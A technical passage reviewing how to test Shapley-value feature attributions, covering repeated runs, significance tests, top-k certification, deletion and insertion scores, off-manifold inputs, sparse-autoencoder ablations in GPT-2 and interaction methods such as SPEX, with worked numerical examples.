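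This correction can hide real sparsity. Suppose a model with five features returns 1 if the first three are all 1, and 0 otherwise. When we compare an instance of ones with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and zero for the other two. With layer 1, each of the first three adds 0 when it enters first and 1 when it enters last, for an average of 0.5. These averages sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the method subtracts 0.1 from each of the five features. The first three get 0.4 each, and the two that the model ignores get −0.1 each. Kelodjou and colleagues prove that layer-1 values satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency, but this example shows that they violate the dummy axiom.

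On real data, the quality of the layer-1 approximation depended on the model. For the Boston housing models, the layer-1 values explained on average 98% to 99% of the variance in the exact values. For a random forest on credit card data, they explained only 2%, though that result comes from ten instances. ST-SHAP also leaves background sampling unchanged. The leading feature can vary a great deal even when the software evaluates every coalition, as it did on the Give Me Some Credit data.

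### Repeating the calculation

The simplest way to measure the effect of chance is to repeat the calculation:

1. Turn off feature selection and save the full list of credits.
2. Keep the model and the instance fixed, and run the calculation about 20 times, with a new background sample and a new coalition seed each time.
3. For each feature, report the median credit, the range of credits and the range of ranks.
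4. Report how often each feature is in the top k, and how often the same k features appear together.
5. If the claim is about more than one trained model, retrain the model and repeat the other steps.

Hwang and colleagues give a report of this kind for the German applicant:

| Feature | Median credit | Range of credits | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
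| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

The stable core is the set of features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no such features, so the bank could not honestly name three main reasons from a single run. The case is unusual, since the median applicant had a stable core of three features.

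Five runs are too few to classify a feature reliably. A feature that reaches the top three in half of all runs would do so in at least four out of five runs 19% of the time, but in at least 16 out of 20 only 0.6% of the time. An analyst who has only one prediction to explain has time for more runs. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain all 9,000 cases once, or about ten seconds per case, so 20 runs for one case would take a little over three minutes.

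The range of credits shows how far one run can differ from another. An analyst who reports the average credit should also give a confidence interval for it. For 20 runs, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.09 times the standard deviation divided by √20.

If the software evaluates every coalition, averaging marginal values over 20 runs with separate backgrounds of 100 cases gives the same result as one run with a background of all 2,000. But neighbourhood values have a small-sample bias that averaging does not remove, so each run should use a large background.

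### Testing whether a contribution is zero

A confidence interval that excludes zero is evidence that a feature's average credit is not zero. But an influential feature can have zero average credit if its positive and negative contributions cancel. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of one coalition at a time. The null hypothesis is that adding feature j to coalition C does not change the distribution of the model's outputs.

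1. Keep C and j at the instance's values and fill in the other features L times, drawing them given the kept ones. Run the model and compute a statistic t, such as the mean of the L outputs.
2. Keep only C, fill in everything else L times, including j, and compute the same statistic. Do this K times.
3. Count how many of these K statistics are at least as large as t. The p-value is (1 + count) / (K + 1).

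If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The test detects only features that raise the output. If the model f has an output between 0 and 1, the analyst can look for features that lower the output by applying the test to 1 − f.

Suppose we test the algorithm that hires exactly the strong applicants, with C empty, j = "strong" and K = 99. The output is always 1 when the instance's strength is kept, and 1 in half the draws when it is not. With L = 1, about half of the 99 statistics equal t, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the test misses the only feature the algorithm uses. With L = 20, the mean output is almost never 1 by chance, so the p-value is 0.01.

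With a larger L, such as 100, the test also rejects the null hypothesis for "male", because keeping "male" raises the share of strong applicants from 50% to 80%. Rejection therefore does not show that the model uses the feature. Marginal draws avoid this problem, and Teneggi and colleagues use them in an experiment with blood smears.

A rejection also applies only to the coalition tested. For example, once "strong" is in the coalition, adding "male" never changes the output, so the p-value is 1. A rejection doesn't mean the contribution is large, either, because as L grows, a test based on the mean will eventually give the smallest possible p-value for any positive contribution, however small.

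The Shapley value is a poor substitute for running the test. For outputs between 0 and 1 and L = 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most 1 − γK/(K + 1), where γ is the feature's average contribution to the coalition. This bound can reach 0.05 only if the contribution is at least 0.95. They also combine a feature's tests over all coalitions by doubling the weighted average of the p-values. The corresponding bound can reach 0.05 only if the feature's Shapley value is at least 0.975.

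The blood-smear experiment shows how restrictive this is. It used a network trained to detect malaria-infected cells and treated each quarter of an image as a feature. In one image, the only quarter with an infected cell had a Shapley value of about 1, and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. Either quarter was enough for a positive result, so each mattered only when the other was absent, and half of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. The bound for the combined test is then about 1, which is useless, even though the hypothesis that the quarter never matters is clearly false.

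A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would work better here. With K = 199, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and multiplying it by eight for the eight tests gives 0.04, which is still below 0.05.

The analyst also needs a correction when testing several features. If 20 features have no effect and the tests are independent, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one test will reject at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction, a test rejects only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, so K must be at least 399. Testing all 20 features with every coalition would take about 10.5 million tests, and each would need a K of over 200 million. Choosing a few features and coalitions in advance is more practical. If the choice comes from an earlier attribution, the tests should use new draws.

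### Certifying the top features

Someone who reports a short list of k features may only need to know that those features have the largest Shapley values. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no feature on the list has a Shapley value more than ε below the true k-th largest value.

The method computes a confidence interval for each of the m features, with an error rate of δ/m, so that all the intervals contain their true values simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. It then finds the lowest lower limit among the k leading features and the highest upper limit among the rest. Sampling stops once this upper limit exceeds this lower limit by no more than ε. If the estimator can sample features separately, the method draws new samples only for the two features that set these limits.

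Certification takes far fewer samples when the gap between credits is wide. Suppose the estimates equal the eight credits in the earlier list, all the intervals have the same width, and ε is 0.005. Certifying the top two requires separating 0.30 from 0.05, and intervals of plus or minus 0.127 are narrow enough. Certifying a top three requires choosing between two features at 0.05, which takes intervals of plus or minus 0.0025. Because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, certifying three features takes about 2,600 times as many samples as certifying two.

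Kariyappa and colleagues certified the top four features for rejected applicants in four credit datasets, with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. On the German data, which had 61 columns in their version, the stopping rule reduced the average number of model evaluations KernelSHAP used from about 221,000 to 28,000. On Give Me Some Credit, the average fell only from about 6,900 to 5,600.

They used a single approved applicant as the baseline, so the guarantee covers the sampling of coalitions but not the choice of baseline. The guarantee may also be weaker than stated, because the method checks its intervals after every new sample, while the interval formula is meant for a single check. Repeated checks make it more likely that the method stops early by chance.

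The guarantee concerns the largest signed values, so an analyst who wants the largest absolute credits has to adapt it. It also does not cover the order of the features on the list. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest recovering the order by running the method for every list length from 1 to k, but did not test this. The analyst would have to divide δ among the runs to keep the overall guarantee. In the eight-feature list, these runs would easily establish the order of the first two features, but no amount of sampling could rank the third above the fourth, because their credits are equal.

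## Testing the few features by keeping and removing them

An attribution can rank the same few features highest in every run and still describe the model badly, because the calculation can repeat the same error. To test these features, an analyst alters the input and runs the model again. If they account for the prediction, the output should hardly change when the analyst keeps only those features, and should change clearly when the analyst removes them.

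### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned these two expectations into scores. If T is the set of the top k features and N is the set of all features, the scores are

sufficiency = f(x) − v(T)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − v(N \ T)

where N \ T means every feature outside T. DeYoung and colleagues delete words instead of filling them in, and their f is the probability of the class that the model predicted. A good list has a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero, so lower sufficiency scores are better. A score near zero shows only that the prediction survives on average under one filling-in rule, which is weaker than a guarantee for every value the other features could take.

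For an additive model with marginal values, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores repeat the attribution, but they become informative when features interact. In the earlier additive example, the top two of the eight features have a sufficiency score of 0.20 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.80, both of which follow directly from their credits.

Suppose f = 0.6 × max(x1, x2) + 0.25 × x3 + 0.15 × x4. Every feature equals 1 at the instance being explained, and removed features take the value 0. The prediction is 1.00, and the Shapley values of x1 through x4 are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15.

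| Pair | Output with only this pair | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this pair | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| x3 with x1 or x2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x4 with x1 or x2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| x3 and x4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| average of all six pairs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The two features with the largest Shapley values, x1 and x2, have the best comprehensiveness of any pair but worse sufficiency than an average pair. Either can replace the other, so keeping both takes a place that x3 could fill, and removing only one leaves their shared effect intact. Someone who wants the shortest list that preserves the prediction would choose x3 with either x1 or x2, whereas someone who wants the pair whose removal changes the prediction most would choose x1 and x2.

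The analyst should therefore report both scores. If both are low, the listed features are enough for the prediction, but other features could replace them. If both are high, the prediction depends on the listed features and on something missing from the list.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Both scores depend on k. A deletion curve avoids choosing a single k by removing features one at a time, in order of credit, and recording the output after each step. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. For the model above, the curves are:

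| Number of features removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in order of credit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Deletion in random order (average) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Insertion in order of credit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Insertion in random order (average) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Researchers usually summarise a curve by its average height or the area under it. Deletion in order of credit averages 0.51, compared with 0.60 for a random order, and lower is better. Insertion in order of credit averages 0.61, barely better than the random order's 0.60. Reporting only the deletion curve would make this ranking look better than it is.

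DeYoung and colleagues average the change in probability after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, to compare documents of different lengths. For a claim of sparsity, the shape of the deletion curve matters more than the average. Curves of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0) both average 0.5, but only the first, which drops immediately, suggests that one feature matters much more than the rest.

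### Comparison with random sets and other methods

A score means little without the scores of other sets of the same size for comparison. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words using LIME, the model's gradients, its attention weights (the weights it uses to combine words) and a random order. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for three of their seven datasets.

| Ranking | Movie reviews | Fact checking (FEVER) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
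|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.437, 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.105, 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058, 0.330 | 0.034, 0.122 | 0.081, 0.487 |

LIME's comprehensiveness was about twice as high on the sentence pairs (0.437) as on fact checking (0.212). But relative to random words, LIME did slightly better on fact checking, where it scored about six times as high, compared with about five times on the sentence pairs. The attention ranking hardly differed from a random one on fact checking. On the sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words did.

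A list of features can look sensible to people even if the model does not rely on those features. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked, while gradients scored 0.016, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the comprehensiveness of the attention ranking was −0.002, almost the same as for random words. DeYoung and colleagues call this kind of explanation plausible but not faithful.

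The random sets must be the same size as the set of top k features, because removing more features usually changes the output more. If none of K random sets does as well as the top k features, the p-value is 1/(K + 1), so the analyst needs at least 19 random sets to reach 5%. With eight features there are only 28 pairs, so the analyst can test them all.

Beating random sets shows only that the ranking contains some information. A better comparison is with a method that takes less computation, such as removing each feature alone and ranking the features by the change in output. In the four-feature model, this method ranks x3 and x4 first, because removing only x1 or only x2 doesn't change the output. That pair has a sufficiency score of 0.60 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.40. The Shapley pair is better on both, so the Shapley values were worth the extra computation here.

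### Off-manifold inputs

The main fault of these tests is that removing features creates off-manifold inputs. If the output changes, it may be because the removed features mattered or because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

Suppose a dataset contains two identical copies of a debt column, x2 and x3, and a model has learned f = x1 − 5 × |x2 − x3|. The copies always agree in real data, so the output there is always x1. Take an instance with x1 = 1 and a debt of 0.8, and replace removed features with 0 for x1 and 0.4 for either copy of debt. The Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for both copies. This attribution is perfectly sparse and correctly describes how the model treats real applicants. But removing x1 lowers the output by 1, while removing a single copy of debt lowers it by 2, because the copies then disagree. A deletion test that removes one feature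 at a time therefore ranks x1 below both copies of debt.

Comparing with random sets doesn't solve this, because some sets produce stranger inputs than others. Strange inputs may also explain some odd results in *ERASER*. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, keeping only the words that LIME ranked highest gave an average sufficiency score of −0.154, so the model was more confident with fragments than with the whole passage. We can't tell from the score whether the missing text contained evidence against the answer or the model behaves erratically on fragments.

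One reply is to retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test case.
2. Replace the top features of each case, for example the top 20%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training cases.
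4. Measure how far accuracy on the altered test cases falls below the original accuracy.

The new model was trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But the test now measures what information remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model used. If the original model relied on one copy of the debt column, removing that copy doesn't hurt the new model's performance, because the new model can learn from the other copy. A correct attribution would then get the worst possible score.

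Retraining also lets the new model learn from the pattern of removed features. If the removed pixels tend to be on the left side of one digit and the right side of another, the new model can recognise the digits from the blanks. ROAR also measures average accuracy over many cases, so it cannot test the explanation of a single prediction.

A second reply is to fill in the removed features more realistically. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the removed pixels harder to detect and requires no retraining.

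For tabular data, the equivalent is to draw the removed features given the kept ones. This is more realistic, but it changes what the test measures and can make a feature the model uses look less important. In the earlier hiring example, the algorithm uses only strength. Removing "strong" for a strong man lowers the average output by 0.5 with marginal draws but by only 0.2 with conditional draws, because conditional draws take his sex into account and 80% of male applicants are strong.

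*F-Fidelity* (2024) combines ideas from both replies. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing, so the training does not depend on any attribution, and then limits how much each test removes to an amount the model can handle. The paper checks the metric by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method, so the correct ranking of the noisy versions is known in advance. On images, time series and text, *F-Fidelity* recovered this ranking more reliably than earlier metrics did. This is useful evidence, but real methods differ in their biases as well as their noise, and a metric that detects noise may still miss a bias.

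*F-Fidelity* also offers a way to infer the size of the true explanation from its scores, which would help in judging sparsity. But the inference assumes that the explanation method is faithful, so an analyst cannot use the same scores both to show that the method is faithful and to count the features.

### Scoring an attribution by its own rule

Every removal test and every Shapley value needs a rule for filling in removed features. If both use the same rule, the test favours the attribution by construction, as the hiring example shows. An additive explanation predicts that the output for a coalition is the baseline of 0.5 plus the credits of the kept features. The marginal credits were 0.50 for strong and 0 for male, and the conditional credits were 0.35 for strong and 0.15 for male. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions from each set of credits over the two coalitions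 that keep one feature.

| Filling-in rule of the test | Error of the marginal credits | Error of the conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0 | 0.0225 |
| conditional | 0.0450 | 0.0225 |

Each attribution beats the other when tested with its own rule. This doesn't show which is better, because they measure different things. Testing an attribution with its own rule can still detect sampling error or strong interactions, but a comparison between methods should include at least one rule that none of them used.

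Anyone testing neighbourhood values must also state which neighbourhood the test uses. Take the step function from earlier sections, which returns 2 × x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise, at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 2. With a bandwidth of 1, the neighbourhood values gave x1 only 9% of the credit. If the test replaces a removed feature's value with values from similar cases, using the same bandwidth, removing x1 lowers the prediction of 8 by 0.5 and removing x2 lowers it by 3.8. If the replacements come from the whole population, removing either feature lowers the prediction by 6. The sparse attribution therefore passes the first test and fails the second, for the same model and instance.

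An analyst who reports removing the top features should therefore also report the test's distance, bandwidth and weighting scheme, and ideally show results for several test bandwidths.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues varied the test bandwidth when they measured how well Neighbourhood SHAP predicts an XGBoost model's outputs for nearby mixed inputs. They tried eight explanation bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 and averaged the errors over 400 runs. The four panels of results cover three datasets, with bike rentals shown once with ten features and once with four. Explanations with narrow bandwidths had significantly lower errors for nearby cases.

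Some of this advantage comes from the baseline rather than from how the credit is divided among the features. The baseline of a neighbourhood explanation is the average prediction for similar cases, which is already close to their outputs. In the earlier example, the four reference cases had predictions of 9, 8, 5 and 2, and the neighbourhood baseline was 8.62, while the ordinary one was 6. When no features are kept, the explanation predicts its baseline, so its error for the nearest case, whose prediction is 9, is 0.38 with the neighbourhood baseline and 3 with the ordinary one, whatever the credits are. A simple control would be to shuffle the credits among the features while leaving the baseline and the total unchanged. If the shuffled explanation predicted nearly as well, the test would provide little evidence about which features matter.

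The masking test on handwritten digits, described earlier, avoids this problem because it uses the credits to choose which pixels to blank out. Off-manifold inputs are also less of a concern than usual, since black is the normal background and an 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3. But the neighbourhood version's advantage over ordinary DeepSHAP was not significant, even though the researchers tuned its bandwidth on validation images and ordinary DeepSHAP has no bandwidth to tune.

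They also ran a ROAR-style test. They took the 20% of features with the largest absolute credit, replaced them with either a global mean or a local mean that gives more weight to similar cases, and retrained the model. They then recorded the absolute change in accuracy for the income data and in R², the share of variance explained, for the bike and housing data.

| Data and type of mean | Ordinary SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
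|---|---|---|---|
| Income, local | 0.276 | 0.364 | 0.233 |
| Income, global | 0.098 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| Bike rentals, local | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.391 |
| Bike rentals, global | 0.189 | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| Boston housing, local | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.177 |
| Boston housing, global | 0.154 | 0.320 | 0.399 |

Neighbourhood SHAP produced a larger change than ordinary SHAP in all six comparisons, including the three with global means, so its advantage does not depend on a filling-in rule that matches its own. Of the three tests, this one gives the best evidence that its top features carry more information. But the best method changes between local and global means on every dataset, and the results include no error bars or comparison with random features. None of the three tests shows that the short lists are sufficient for individual predictions.

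### Removing learned features inside a language model

Researchers can also remove features inside a model instead of altering its input. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features, and often find them easier to interpret than single neurons. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether Shapley values identify the learned features that influence the model.

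They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at its seventh layer. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the sentiment from the feature activations at the end of the sentence. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, with accuracies of 76% and 74%.
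2. Attribute the probe's output to the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient × input (the gradient times the feature's difference from a baseline). The probe's own weights served as a cheap baseline.
3. Change one feature inside GPT-2, either by setting it to zero or by adding to it, and record how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

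The autoencoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, which changes the output even without any edits to its features. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore measured each effect relative to a run that passed through the autoencoder unedited. This control separates the effect of removing features from the effect of imperfect reconstruction. Tests that alter the input usually lack an equivalent control.

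They scored importance by the rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its effect, and direction by the rank correlation between the signed values. These are the results for adding to each of 116 features at the end of the sentence:

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear, probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
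| Network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network, gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the linear probe, integrated gradients and gradient × input are mathematically identical to SHAP, so they add no evidence. SHAP gave some information about which features matter but none about the direction of their effect. Only the probe's weights, which require no extra computation, predicted that direction.

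For the network probe, the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. Small samples of features also gave unreliable results. When the researchers added to the features at every word, SHAP's importance correlation for the network probe was −0.30 on one random draw of 20 features, compared with 0.21 on all 116. Across ten such draws, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction.

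The study also compared how well each sentence's own SHAP values and SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences predict a feature's importance. For each of 100 sentences, the researchers set the leading features to zero one at a time. Many of the features with high average values were inactive in the sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Including these features favors the sentence's own values, which had a correlation of 0.41 with importance for the linear probe, against −0.27 for the averages. The table therefore shows the correlations for active features only.

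| Probe and score | Sentence's own values | Averaged values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear, direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Network, importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Network, direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

The advantage of the sentence's own values over averaged values in importance disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the network. Their advantage in direction remains, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The correlations for the sentence's own values are still weak, at 0.14 and 0.09. Most of the gap exists because the averaged values tended to have the wrong direction.

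In a final experiment on 100 pairs of sentences, the researchers made edits with known effects on sentiment, either deleting the only emotive word from a sentence or appending a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They scored each attribution method by the probability that it ranked a feature whose activation had changed above a randomly chosen feature, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, and the probe's weights scored 0.610 and 0.503. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the low scores on deletions were not due to GPT-2 responding less to them.

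Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The position of the edit could also explain the difference. An inserted word always came near the end of the sentence, where they measured the activations, while a deleted word could come from anywhere in it. Moving the inserted clause to the front would test this.

The attributions explain a probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2. A feature can help a probe predict sentiment without influencing what GPT-2 generates next, so the weak correlations do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. The researchers chose this design because people who use such attributions usually want to know about the language model. The results cover one small model, one layer and one task.

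### A few interactions among many inputs

A short list of single features can fail these tests because the model depends on a few combinations of features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination.

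To see the size of the problem, suppose the sentiment score is 0 without either word, −1 with only one of them, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. They predict a score of 0.5 for either word alone, when the true score is −1. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean)

Over the four combinations, R² is −0.64, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

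SPEX searches for a few interactions that together predict the output for any masked version of the input. It uses a Fourier transform over masks, which writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of inputs. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether the number of kept inputs in the set is odd or even. In the example, the term for the pair has size 0.75, and the constant and the two single-word terms each have size 0.25.

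The difficulty is finding the large terms. With 1,000 inputs there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so a method cannot try them all. SPEX instead borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal:

1. Choose masks in structured groups, so that the terms fall into a limited number of sums. If only a few terms are large, many of these sums contain just one large term.
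2. Shift the masks in a planned way and run the model on them. The sign of a large term flips in a pattern that identifies which inputs belong to it.
3. Decode the pattern, subtract the term from the other sums that contain it, and repeat until no new terms appear.

With the paper's settings, 1,000 inputs require roughly 38,000 model runs. The method depends on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when many terms are large.

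Researchers tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets, using the language models DistilBERT and Llama-3.2-3B. For each example, they measured R² over 10,000 random masks that SPEX had not used for fitting. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that credit single inputs. On inputs short enough for methods that try every interaction, SPEX was competitive with the best of those methods.

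This measure is circular in the same way as other tests that share a rule with the method. SPEX fits random masks, which remove about half the inputs, while Shapley values give most weight to coalitions that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. Kang and colleagues partly address this by including Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally. But a review with half its words masked is an off-manifold input, and predicting the model's output for it differs from explaining the original prediction.

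The removal test is closer to that purpose. Kang and colleagues used each explanation to choose the r inputs whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and measured the change relative to the original output. With 32 to 63 inputs, SPEX did better than every other method on the two question-answering datasets. On the film reviews, it did about as well as methods limited to pairs of inputs. With more inputs, it outperformed all the methods that credit single inputs.

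Interactions can also make an explanation more informative. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

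*ProxySPEX* (2025) fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs for masked inputs and extracts the interactions between inputs from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and is 20% more faithful than methods that attribute the output to single inputs. The inputs it selects also influence the output over 20% more than the inputs those methods select.

A prediction that depends on only a few interactions can still depend on many features. Twenty pairs can involve forty different words, and the Shapley values would then spread the credit over all forty. A rule that is simple to state can also have many Fourier terms. For example, a model that returns 1 when ten particular inputs are all present, and 0 otherwise, has 1,024 Fourier terms of equal size. Kang and colleagues use the Fourier transform anyway because small errors in the model's outputs remain small in the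 terms, whereas a transform based on "all of these are present" can amplify them.

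## Comparing the attribution with feature sets proved sufficient

A stricter check than the sufficiency score is to search for an input that matches the instance on the listed features but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, the listed features guarantee the prediction, and this result doesn't depend on any rule for filling in the other features.

### Minimal sufficient sets

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, so leaving any one of them out breaks the guarantee. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

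*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses these definitions to criticise Shapley attributions. One of its examples is a classifier with three binary features. It returns the value of x2 if x1 is 1, and the value of x3 if x1 is 0.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
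| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output for the instance (1, 1, 1) is 1. To find an abductive explanation, start with all three features and try to release each in turn:

1. Release x1. The inputs that still match the instance on x2 and x3 are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Both give 1, so x1 can go.
2. Release x2 as well. The input (1, 0, 1) matches on x3 but gives 0, so x2 has to stay.
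3. Release x3 instead. The input (0, 1, 0) matches on x2 but gives 0, so x3 has to stay.

The result is {x2, x3}. Trying x3 first gives {x1, x2} instead. These are the only abductive explanations, so all three features are relevant. For the instance (1, 0, 1), whose output is 0, the only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant.

An abductive explanation is minimal in that no feature can be removed from it without losing sufficiency, but another explanation may have fewer features. If a model returns 1 when x1 is 1 or when x2 and x3 are both 1, then {x1} and {x2, x3} are both abductive explanations for (1, 1, 1), and the procedure can return either. Several explanations can also have the same size, as in the earlier max example, where each of the three features is sufficient alone.

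### The objection to Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight inputs as equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values agree. The value function for each instance is:

| Features kept | v at (1, 1, 1) | v at (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
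| x1 and x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley formula then gives:

| Feature | Relevant at (1, 1, 1)? | Shapley value | Relevant at (1, 0, 1)? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | 0 | yes | −0.25 |
| x2 | yes | 0.375 | yes | −0.375 |
| x3 | yes | 0.125 | no | 0.125 |

The relevant feature x1 has a Shapley value of zero at (1, 1, 1), while the irrelevant feature x3 has a nonzero value at (1, 0, 1). Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter.

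x1's attribution is zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Adding x1 raises the value by 0.25 if only x2 is already in the coalition and lowers it by 0.25 if only x3 is. The single-reference credits described earlier would show this, because x1 gets 0.5 in the comparison with (0, 1, 0), −0.5 in the comparison with (0, 0, 1), and 0 in the other six.

x3 gets credit for a different reason. When x3 enters before x1, half of the reference cases have x1 = 0, and in those cases x3 determines the output. Two inactive features in Amoukou and Brunel's regional model got credit for the same reason.

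Neighbourhood values reduce this second problem but not the first. At (1, 0, 1), x3 has 17% of the absolute credit. x3's share falls to 10% if each mismatch with the instance halves a reference case's weight, and to about 6% if each mismatch quarters it. At (1, 1, 1), however, x1 gets exactly zero credit at every bandwidth, because its positive and negative contributions shrink together.

Larger models can have worse errors. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no classifier and an instance for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value or ties for it. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such classifiers.

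The most troubling example for judging sparsity has only two features and comes from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The model returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. The prediction for the instance (1, 1) is 1, and the average over all four inputs is 0.75. Keeping x1 alone gives 1, and keeping x2 alone gives an average of 1.25. So x1 gets (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, and x2 gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

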